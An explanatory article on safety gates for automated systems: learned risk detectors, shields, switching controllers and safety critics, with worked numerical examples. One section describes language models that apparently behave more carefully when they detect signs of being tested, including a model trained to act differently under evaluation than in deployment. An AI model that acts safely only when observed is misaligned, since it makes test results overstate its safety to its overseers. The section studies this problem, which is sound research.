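# Careful behaviour that depends on a learned risk detector

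## What does it mean for careful behaviour to depend on a risk detector?

Many automated systems have an ordinary behaviour that gets the work done, a careful behaviour that prevents harm, and a detector that switches between them. Examples include factory robots, software agents that learn by trial and error and, less visibly, language models that refuse some requests and answer others. The detector limits how safe such a system can be, because the system continues with its ordinary behaviour when the detector misses a danger.

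A robot arm that tightens screws is about the simplest case. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, put an arm and a worker at the same engine block. The arm drove in three screws while the worker did other jobs. A neural network located the worker's body in depth-camera images, and a controller compared the distance between body and arm with a required minimum. The arm could move at up to 1.6 metres per second when the worker was farther away than this minimum. When the worker was closer, the controller slowed the arm to a speed at which a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for robots that share space with people. For hands and forearms, that speed was 0.1 metres per second. Slowing down is the system's only careful behaviour, and it happens only if the network detects a body.

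Running the arm slowly all the time makes the job take longer. In a feasibility study, the job took 35.08 seconds that way, compared with 26.98 seconds with a conventional laser scanner, which cannot tell a person from any other moving object, and 22.78 seconds with the best of the neural networks. The study covered only one worker and one task, and the system has no safety certificate, but the direction of the result is unsurprising. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* states that most safety improvements for robots working beside people reduce efficiency, and that lower efficiency makes the robots less welcome.

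Caution has different drawbacks in other systems. A robot can avoid all collisions by never moving, but then it can't do tasks that require movement. Early self-driving prototypes sometimes settled for the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap in traffic, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) recall in *The Safety Filter*. A language model is less helpful whenever it turns down a harmless request. Hsu and colleagues also give the theoretical case for a detector. If a detector overrode only those actions after which nothing could guarantee safety, the agent could still perform its task as well as the safety rule allows. They add that nobody can compute such a detector for most robots of practical interest.

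### The gated policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour works best. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the agent. At each step the agent is in some state (its own position and whatever matters in its surroundings) and takes an action. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that picks an action for each state. The reward is a number that scores each step for progress on the task. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

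Reward alone does not make an agent careful. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge, which may tip the carton over many times before it learns a good technique. The paper therefore adds a second signal, which is 1 if a state breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. It also adds a safety constraint, which requires the probability of a future violation, with later violations counting for less, to stay below a chosen limit.

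One way to meet a constraint of this sort is to train a single policy on both aims at once. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) sets out the standard version, which caps the expected total of a safety cost, and points out that the resulting guarantee is only statistical. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that the two aims pull against each other during training and can leave the agent mediocre at the task. They use two policies instead. A task policy pursues the reward and ignores the constraint, while a recovery policy (other authors say backup or fallback policy) steers away from danger. In state *s* the task policy proposes an action *a*, a detector gives the pair a risk score *g*(*s*, *a*), and the agent follows a rule:

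> If *g*(*s*, *a*) > τ, take the recovery policy's action. Otherwise take *a*.

Here τ is a threshold that the designer sets. The detector together with its threshold is the gate, and an agent that obeys the rule has a gated policy. The switch can be partial, but careful behaviour still starts only when the score crosses the threshold. For example, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a vehicle controller that mixes braking into the task policy's command, at a fixed ratio, once the room left for stopping falls below a threshold.

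The gate has to detect hazards, meaning situations or proposed actions from which a violation can follow. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a drone flying at a wall too fast to turn away is already unsafe, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) formally makes the same distinction, between states that satisfy the constraints now and states from which the current policy will continue to satisfy them. The gate therefore has to predict violations early enough for the system to act. In the screwing experiment, the network with the shortest job time took up to 0.81 seconds from image to slowed arm. A worker walking at the assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second covers 1.3 metres in that time, so the minimum distance had to be increased accordingly.

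### Where the gate sits

Some gates are calculations from a known model of the machine. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in an unmapped building. Its gate rejects any move after which the robot could no longer brake to a stop within the space it has already found to be free. They can prove that the robot never collides, whatever the task policy proposes, if it starts at rest in free space, nothing else in the building moves, and its sensors and model of its own motion are right. Because the gate passes an action only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards, braking remains available at every step. Control engineers call the whole assembly a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a fallback policy, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides the task policy. Shields, which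 block or replace actions that a model marks as unsafe, also belong to this family.

According to Hsu and colleagues, the exact version of this calculation stops being practical beyond about six continuous state variables, and a camera image has far more. In such cases, designers train the gate from data as a separate component. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) did this for a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector. Their gate is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the chance of a future violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. When the risk is high or there is little evidence, the gate hands control to a recovery policy trained beforehand on human demonstrations. The arm had between 13.4% and 57.1% fewer unsafe events than under methods that hand over control based on estimated risk alone. The learned system no longer comes with a proof, however. Shithil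 and Liu state that it gives no formal guarantee of zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy come from finite data.

The gate can also be implicit in a single trained network, with no separate part that acts as the detector. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models that take in text and images by having them control a robot, in a simulator and in simpler written versions of the same tasks. In one task, the operator asks for everything that needs cooling to be put in a fridge for reagents, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. A matched control keeps the instruction and the scene but removes the hazard. A model that completes the control and declines the dangerous version behaves as if it contained a gate, but this comparison is the only evidence that it contains one.

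That evidence is harder to interpret than the score of a separate detector. In a system built on the rule above, a score over the threshold forces the switch, but a trained network can recognise a hazard in writing and still not behave carefully. In 73% of the episodes that ended in the hazardous action, the model's output or reasoning had flagged the hazard beforehand. A model can also refuse without understanding the hazard, and *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that a single safe-or-unsafe score cannot distinguish that refusal from an informed one.

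### Gates on hazards and gates on being observed

When a gate is implicit, it may be unclear what the gate responds to. Careful behaviour might switch on when the input contains signs that somebody is testing or watching the system. That would be an observation gate, whereas the gates described so far are hazard gates. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an unusually pure example, a language model that researchers trained to write type hints (notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable holds) under evaluation and to leave them out in deployment. Leaving out a type hint endangers nobody, so no hazard can explain the difference.

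It is usually hard to tell from outside whether a model is responding to a hazard or to signs of a test, mainly because safety tests present hazards. A model that refuses a request about nerve agents may be responding to the nerve agents, or to the fact that such requests often come from testers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that high-stakes tasks can by themselves give a model reason to suspect a test, since hardly anybody deploys models on such tasks yet. It adds, reassuringly, that if models are later deployed on these tasks, the tasks should raise the same suspicion, so the test would still have predicted the behaviour.

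In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight language models the same harmful requests and varied only the framing. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the answer. Somebody who saw only the answers would have little chance of telling whether the prompt had raised the stakes or announced an observer.

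Correlations are no easier to interpret. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful prompts that often lead it to mention tests. It refused in 34.7% of the runs in which it voiced no suspicion and in 79.8% of those in which it wrote that the user was testing its safety. The suspicion may have caused the extra refusals, which would suggest an observation gate, or the most blatant prompts may have produced both. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a cue that signalled a safety test raised refusal of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points and of harmless ones by only 3.9. The cue may act largely through the hazard gate, as if it lowered the threshold. Mixed cases like this may well be more common than pure ones.

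The distinction matters because a hazard gate fails where the danger is hard to recognise, while an observation gate fails wherever nobody seems to be watching. That covers most ordinary use, so test results make a system with an observation gate look safer than it is. The obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that in simulated deployments the model GPT-5.2 showed awareness of a test at rates much closer to those in real use than to those in traditional evaluations. However, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which counts the model's explicit remarks about being tested, concedes that their absence is no evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

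### What a miss costs

A gate can miss a hazard by scoring it as safe, and the task policy then carries on. It can also raise a false alarm by scoring a safe situation as hazardous, which makes the agent careful unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold catches some hazards the gate would otherwise miss, but usually adds false alarms. Implicit gates seem to face a similar trade-off, since the safest models in Alt's tests also showed signs of declining harmless tasks.

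Many misses happen because the situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike the detector's training data. Shithil and Liu warn that a learned model's predictions can be too optimistic in unfamiliar regions, so that unsafe actions pass as safe. Bricher and Müller found that their recognition method did not detect a person in some body poses. Their rule slows the robot arm when a body part comes too close, but there is no distance to check when the method fails to detect the person.

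In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000,000 decisions and meets a hazard in 10,000 of them. A hazard leads to a violation 20% of the time under the task policy and 1% of the time under the recovery policy.

| Arrangement | Hazards caught | Violations in caught hazards | Violations in missed hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Constant caution | all 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
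| Gate that catches 95% | 9,500 | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| Gate that catches 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

In general, with *H* hazards, a catch rate *c*, and violation rates *t* under the task policy and *r* under the recovery policy, the total number of violations is *H* × [*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *t*]. The 95% gate is a good trade-off. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on 2% of the 990,000 safe decisions. It then raises 19,800 false alarms and 9,500 correct ones, so about two thirds of its interventions are needless. Even so, the agent is careful in under 3% of its decisions and avoids more than nine tenths of the violations.

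With the 50% gate, the weak point is the catch rate. A perfect recovery policy would reduce total violations only from 1,050 to 1,000, because the remaining 1,000 all happen while the recovery policy is switched off. One extra percentage point of catch rate removes 19 violations, so fewer than three extra points would prevent as many violations as perfecting the recovery policy.

The table also assumes that missed hazards are no worse than caught ones, so that the 20% applies to both. If the task policy instead fails in 40% of the hazards that the 95% gate misses, and in slightly under 20% of the rest, so that the total without a gate is still 2,000, the total with the gate rises from 195 to 295. The total with the gate could also be lower than 195, if the gate mostly missed borderline cases that the task policy would have handled anyway. But a detector tends to fail in situations that were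 rare in its training data, and if the task policy learned from similar data, it has had little practice in them too.

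## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

The designer of a shield supplies a safety rule and a model of the environment. An algorithm then works out, usually before the agent starts to act, which actions could lead to a violation in each situation the model covers. The original kind of shield blocks every such action as long as the model is right, but it can miss real hazards where the model is wrong, so a shield's reliability depends mostly on its model.

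### From a safety rule to a set of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds at most 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn to keep energy use low.

The designer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". In the tank example, the level must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The method only accepts rules whose violations become certain after finitely many steps, such as "the tank never overflows". This excludes "the tank eventually fills up", because a tank that hasn't filled yet could always still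 fill later. A program then turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and stores the information needed to check the rule (here, how long ago the valve last switched).

The designer also needs an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states. In the tank's abstraction, up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. It contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, since the rule doesn't involve heating. An abstraction has to include every relevant event that can happen, though it may also include events that never do.

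Next, an algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each round, an opponent representing the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. To solve the game, the algorithm usually starts with the set of all states in which the rule is unbroken. It then deletes every state in which the opponent can pick an observation that leaves the agent no way to stay in the remaining set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The states that remain are the winning region, from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

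The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region. In the tank example, the agent can't open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres each second while nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed while up to 3 litres flow out. The algorithm derived both limits, which are not in the rule, and this is how a shield can act on a hazard several steps before the violation.

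Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction permits. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would make a later violation possible whatever the agent did next. The real environment may be more benign, so a coarse abstraction still causes false alarms.

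### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A designer can put the shield before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, so the agent learns as if the unsafe actions didn't exist. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This arrangement also works for a policy that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

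If a shield corrects the agent's actions instead of giving it a list of safe ones, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about an action it proposed but never carried out. The designer can penalise that action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, with either option, a correcting shield has to stay on after training.

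Their experiments suggest that a shield need not slow learning. An agent that steered a simulated car around a block learned faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, only one agent found the best path. It submitted its three highest-ranked actions in order, the shield picked the first safe one, and the agent received no penalties for rejected actions.

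### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds under conditions that the designer has to secure by other means:

- The agent starts in the winning region, and the environment carries out the action that the shield passes.
- Every safety-relevant sequence of events that can happen in reality is also possible in the abstraction. If the shield works with probabilities, those have to be right too, or lie within stated bounds.
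- The labels are correct. A label is the fact about a state that the rule refers to, such as "level above 99 litres" or simply "unsafe".
- The sensors deliver the correct label to the shield at every step.

The original experiments barely tested these conditions. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The submarine never broke the two rules, but the experiment didn't show whether a shield would work if it had to estimate the oxygen level from an image. A robot's shield usually has to make similar estimates.

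When an observation contradicts the abstraction, the algorithm counts this as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. From then on every action counts as winning, so the shield blocks nothing. A designer could instead use the contradiction to stop the agent, since it proves that the abstraction is wrong, but the published construction doesn't include this.

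### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation with any probability, however small. On slippery ground that may rule out nearly everything. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested one in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where it allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent trained purely for reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment, with states, actions and the probabilities of what follows each action.)

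Probabilistic shields therefore tolerate a limited risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical version. Let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that the next *h* steps are safe if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and afterwards behaves as safely as it can. The shield follows a rule:

> Allow *a* if *P*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 1 − θ. If no action passes, allow those whose *P* is within κ of the best.

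The designer chooses the horizon *h*, the risk threshold θ and the margin κ. The second sentence matters because an agent can, through bad luck, reach a state where every action is too risky.

An invented example shows how much the shield's decisions depend on the probabilities. A robot stands in front of a row of four icy cells with a pit alongside. Each move from an icy cell ends in the pit with probability *p* and otherwise takes the robot one cell forward, and the robot can't stop or turn round on the ice. There is also a longer, dry detour. The shield looks ten steps ahead with a threshold of 5%.

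The risk of crossing is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. If *p* is 1% in the model, the calculated risk is 3.9%, and the shield lets the robot step onto the ice. If the true value of *p* is 4%, the real risk is 15.1%, about three times the limit. The shield would have blocked the move for any *p* above 1.27%, so underestimating *p* by 0.3 percentage points can be enough to make it allow a move it should block. Such errors are easy to make. Suppose the designer tests the ice 100 times and sees one slip. The natural estimate is 1%, but if the true slip probability were 4%, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing at most one slip in 100 tests.

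Risk also accumulates, even if the model is right and *p* is 1%. The shield scores each decision separately, so it allows the crossing every time the robot returns to the ice. Over ten crossings, the risk of a fall grows to 33%.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) raise a similar objection to the probabilistic shield that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020, writing that it has no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice. Their own shield adds to every state a budget for the probability of a future violation. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than its unavoidable risk. A robot with a budget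 of 5% can cross the ice once. If it arrives safely, it has about 1.1% left, which is too little for a second crossing.

With this bookkeeping, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove that the total risk stays below the limit both during and after training. Their agents stayed safe in six test environments, the largest a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states. However, the method enlarges the set of states and actions, and in two bridge-crossing worlds the agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one. The shield also needs the true probabilities of everything that affects safety.

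Heck and colleagues examine the same 2020 design, which compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available in that state. If the lowest risk is zero, a shield that compares them by ratio blocks every action that carries any risk, as a classical shield does. Heck and colleagues also tried a version that compares them by difference, but it was often too permissive. In a power-management task, it blocked nothing at limits of 1%, 5% and 20%, so the reward-driven agent reached a bad state with a probability of 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

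They also prove that a shield that has to tolerate some risk cannot have both classical properties, which are enforcing the limit on risk and never interfering with an agent that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to certain disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. An agent that takes the bad door only in the left room stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room, but an agent that takes it in either room always ends in disaster. When an agent tries to take the bad door in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. Blocking the door may therefore interfere with an agent that respects the limit, but a shield that blocks in neither room fails to stop an agent that would take the bad door in both from exceeding it.

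So a safe shield has to decide in advance which risks it will allow, for instance the bad door on the left but never the one on the right. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of what the agent tries to do. They add a choice to those the shield allows only if the riskiest agent it would then permit still stays within the limit. In the power-management task, a shield built this way while the agent was running kept the risk to 1.0%, 4.7% and 6.2% under the three limits. This method also assumes a fully known MDP.

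### Shields whose model comes from data

Designers rarely know the exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) estimates them from samples and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. Its shield uses the same kind of risk budget, but assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. The real risk stays below the limit if the true probabilities lie within all the intervals, which holds with a confidence that the designer sets.

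For the icy row, one slip in 100 tests gives a 95% interval for the slip probability from almost zero to 5.4%. At the upper end, the crossing risk is about 20%, so a robust shield blocks the move that was allowed under the simple estimate. The robust shield needs a lot of data to become less cautious. If the true slip probability is 1% and the tests keep showing that rate, the designer needs more than 6,000 tests before the upper end of the interval falls below 1.27%.

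The experiments used two variants each of Pacman, a data-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met their safety targets, while shields built on simple estimates often missed them with small or moderate numbers of samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, however, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the target. The proof is stronger evidence here than the tests, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, which is too few to tell a violation rate of 1% from one of 3%.

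The proof still needs an assumption about events that never occurred in the samples. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, no number of samples can show that an unseen outcome is impossible. The designer must either know which states can follow which or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. The method also collects its data in a simulator by trying every action in every state, including dangerous ones.

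Brorholt and colleagues, whose work appeared in August, wanted the agent to be reasonably safe during data collection too. Their shield starts with wide intervals, and an algorithm recomputes it every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience. A cautious shield blocks actions for which there is little data, which prevents the agent from collecting more. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield during the 5% of steps when it explores at random.

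They tested the method in five small simulated worlds, 100 times each, with a threshold of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps. The final policy entered an unsafe state in 8.3% of episodes in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 4.5% in a grid with a predator, 3.6% in a grid with sinkholes, 3.9% near a gravity well and none at a crossroads. The aircraft task exceeded the threshold because hardly any action there passed the shield's test, so the shield mostly fell back on the least risky action. The shield's estimates also favoured the route the agent already flew, because frequent visits narrowed the intervals there and made that route look safer than alternatives the agent had barely tried.

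How far ahead the shield looked mattered as much as the risk estimates. At the crossroads, the road with the higher reward carries a risk that the shield can detect only if it looks far enough ahead.

| Horizon (steps) | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

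However, lengthening the horizon from six steps to 200 reduced the average reward near the gravity well from 24.6 to 1.2. Brorholt and colleagues still assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action, and that the shield always has the exact state.

In *RECREG*, published in October, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) remove the need to know which states can follow which. They train a recovery policy alongside the task policy, much as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the recovery policy is below that step's threshold. The thresholds for all steps add up to the overall limit. The risk can be estimated from known probabilities, from a model the agent learns from its own experience, or from a safety critic without a model.

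The guarantee gets weaker as the designer's knowledge shrinks. If the probabilities are known and the recovery policy is safe enough at the start, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the model is built from experience, the guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. Up to a constant factor, (*H*/ε)² × |*S*| × log(|*A*||*S*|/δ) tries of each action in each state is enough, where *H* is the horizon, ε the tolerated error, |*S*| and |*A*| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For 400 states, four actions, a horizon of 100 steps, an error of 1% and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 400 billion. That is a worst-case figure, and the experiments used far fewer tries. But the tries include dangerous actions, which the agent has to survive before the guarantee begins. With a critic alone, the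 guarantee applies only to the eventual result of learning, if learning continues long enough.

In the tests with known probabilities, 95.1% of episodes in the data-streaming task were safe, against a target of 96%. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfall to measurement error, which is plausible for a gap of 0.9 points. The shield met its targets in the other three environments, with 100% of episodes safe in a bridge-crossing task and 99.7% in both a bomb grid and a small Pacman. When the agent had to learn the risks, it reached the target in almost every environment, and most of the exceptions had many states. Another version, for Seaquest and simulated robots, works from images and uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. It had a low violation rate in Seaquest, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. All versions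 also assume that if an action is too risky in the long run, that risk can already be detected within the horizon.

### Dangers that the rule leaves out

None of these three methods can block a danger that is absent from its safety rule, except by accident. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues takes the set of safe states as given. The robust shield bounds only the probability of breaking the written rule. In RECREG, only states labelled "unsafe" count against the recovery policy during training. In the Seaquest tests, one rule required the submarine to avoid enemy hits, while the other only required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A hit does not by itself break the second rule, so nothing in that rule makes the shield steer away from enemies unless a hit would delay the surfacing.

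More data doesn't help when the rule leaves out a hazard, and can make the problem worse. Suppose the rule mentions only the pit, and a worker is on the dry detour around the ice. Once the designer correctly measures the slip probability as 4%, the shield blocks the ice and leaves the robot only the path that leads to the worker.

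## How does a switching controller decide when to take over?

A switching controller chooses between a task policy and a recovery policy, whereas a shield sorts all the available actions. At each step, the controller's gate checks whether the recovery policy could still prevent a violation if the task policy acted once more. Engineers have based this test on braking formulas, recorded accidents and simulations run before every action.

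### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers were already using switching controllers in the 1990s, in the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety proof, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified. A decision module switches to the baseline controller as soon as the advanced one proposes an action that would leave the baseline controller unable to guarantee safety. The advanced controller is the task policy, the baseline controller is the recovery policy, and the decision module is the gate. Engineers need to verify only the recovery policy and the gate, so the task policy can be anything, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

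In the original version, the baseline controller stays in charge until someone re-enables the advanced one by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, lets the system return control to the advanced controller automatically. It also retrains the advanced controller, here a neural network, while the baseline controller runs the machine.

One of their examples is a simulated rover that drives to a target between 12 round obstacles. It has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs *v*²/3.2 metres to stop from a speed of *v*. A state is recoverable if the rover can stop at least 0.2 metres short of any obstacle. The designers add 0.01 metres for obstacles that might protrude between two of the rover's 32 distance sensors. The rover therefore needs 0.41 metres of free space at full speed. Every tenth of a second,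 the gate simulates the proposed action for one step and switches to the baseline controller if the free space would drop below the required amount.

The test for handing control back must be stricter, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate at every step. The rover's neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a related problem in a robot whose target lay behind an obstacle. The task policy steered towards the target and the recovery policy steered away from the obstacle, so the robot moved back and forth at the edge of the risky zone. Sometimes it was still stuck there after training.

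The neural network keeps proposing actions for retraining while the baseline controller drives. A simulation works out what each proposal would have led to, and the network receives a large penalty for any that would have been unrecoverable. The gate switched to the baseline controller in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the retrained network without a gate from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865.

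A second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, whose baseline controller turns off the insulin pump. A deliberately under-trained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Both experiments assumed that the controllers always have access to the full state of the system. They show that retraining works, but not how well the gate would work with poor sensors.

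### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

A controller that waits until just before the task policy would break a rule may switch too late to prevent a violation, as with the drone flying at a wall. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a curb.

If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 69 metres from 120 km/h. The table compares gates that use a fixed time horizon with one that checks the remaining distance against the braking distance.

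| When braking starts | Result at 80 km/h | Result at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds before the curb | Hits it at 77 km/h | Hits it at 117 km/h |
| 1 second before the curb | Hits it at 42 km/h | Hits it at 87 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds before the curb | Stops in time | Hits it at 63 km/h |
| When the remaining distance equals the braking distance | Stops in time | Stops in time |

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a three-state system. In the start state, the recovery policy stays put and the task policy moves to a middle state. From the middle state, both policies lead to a violation. A gate that checks only the next state allows the move, because the middle state itself is safe. Checking more steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because a longer chain of middle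 states can always put the violation beyond the last step checked.

The gate should instead keep the system inside a recoverable set *R*. This set contains no unsafe states, and if the recovery policy acts in any state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*. The gate lets the task policy act only if the next state will be in *R*. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. If the system starts in *R*, it therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state.

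This rule can be too cautious. In another example by Miller and colleagues, the task policy returns from the middle state to the start, while the recovery policy would still cause a violation from the middle state. Using the task policy all the time is safe, but the gate never lets it act because the recoverable set contains only the start state. The set depends on the recovery policy. If a car's only recovery policy is to brake, its gate has to block manoeuvres that a good driver could safely complete by steering.

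Miller and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train the switching rule itself. The rule typically receives a reward for every step that the task policy controls, and the penalty for a violation is larger than the total of these rewards could ever be. For a maximum reward of *r* per step, a discount factor γ (the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay) and *n* states, the penalty is *r*/(γⁿ(1 − γ)). In practice they replace *n* with the maximum number of steps in a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 times the maximum reward for one step.

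The best switching rule under these rewards is provably safe whenever a safe rule exists. The proof doesn't cover the trained network, because training may not find the best rule. In tests with five simulated vehicle scenarios, the network had no violations, while gates that looked a fixed time ahead had some. The network often let the task policy act over 50% more of the time than those gates did, although in two scenarios one of the gates let it act more.

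### How a safety critic learns from violations

No simple formula gives the point at which a robot arm can no longer avoid knocking over a block. A safety critic can learn this from examples. Its output *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a given policy. The estimate should satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the value at one step to the value at the next:

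> *Q*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) = *cₜ* + (1 − *cₜ*) × γ × E[*Q*(*sₜ₊₁*, *aₜ₊₁*)]

Here *cₜ* is 1 if state *sₜ* breaks the safety rule and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor, and E is the average over what could happen next. The factor (1 − *cₜ*) is there because an episode ends at the first violation. Training adjusts the critic to make the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible on recorded steps.

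Only violations need a label, and the equation carries this information back to earlier steps. Suppose a robot hits a wall at step 10 and γ is 0.8. The value at step 10 is 1. Once the critic has learned this, it can learn 0.8 for step 9, then 0.64 for step 8, and so on down to 0.33 for step 5 and 0.26 for step 4. If only half of the possible continuations from a state lead to the wall, the value there is half what it would be if all of them did.

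The score therefore depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it would happen. With γ = 0.8, a score of 0.33 can mean a certain crash in five steps or a 41% chance of a crash at the next step. The threshold therefore also limits how far ahead the gate reacts. At a threshold of 0.3, the gate reacts to a certain crash five steps ahead, but not to one six steps ahead. Thananjeyan and colleagues used these values in one of their navigation tasks. In a maze, they used a threshold of 0.15 and γ = 0.5, so an accurate critic would trigger the gate only two steps before a certain collision.

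In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive a threshold from the same relationship. They call a state a dead end if a violation will follow whatever the agent does. If every dead end leads to a violation within *H* steps, a threshold of γᴴ keeps the agent out of all of them. The proof requires an exact critic and an environment without randomness.

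### Recovery RL

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) combines a safety critic with a learned recovery policy. Before the agent starts on its task, the designers deliberately cause violations under controlled conditions. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting tasks, they added random noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks. The resulting datasets each had 6,000 to 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 to 3,466 contained violations.

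The critic and the recovery policy both learn from this data. In the simpler, model-free version, the recovery policy is a network that learns to choose the action with the lowest critic score. In the model-based version, a learned model predicts the next few steps, and the recovery policy picks the actions with the lowest total score.

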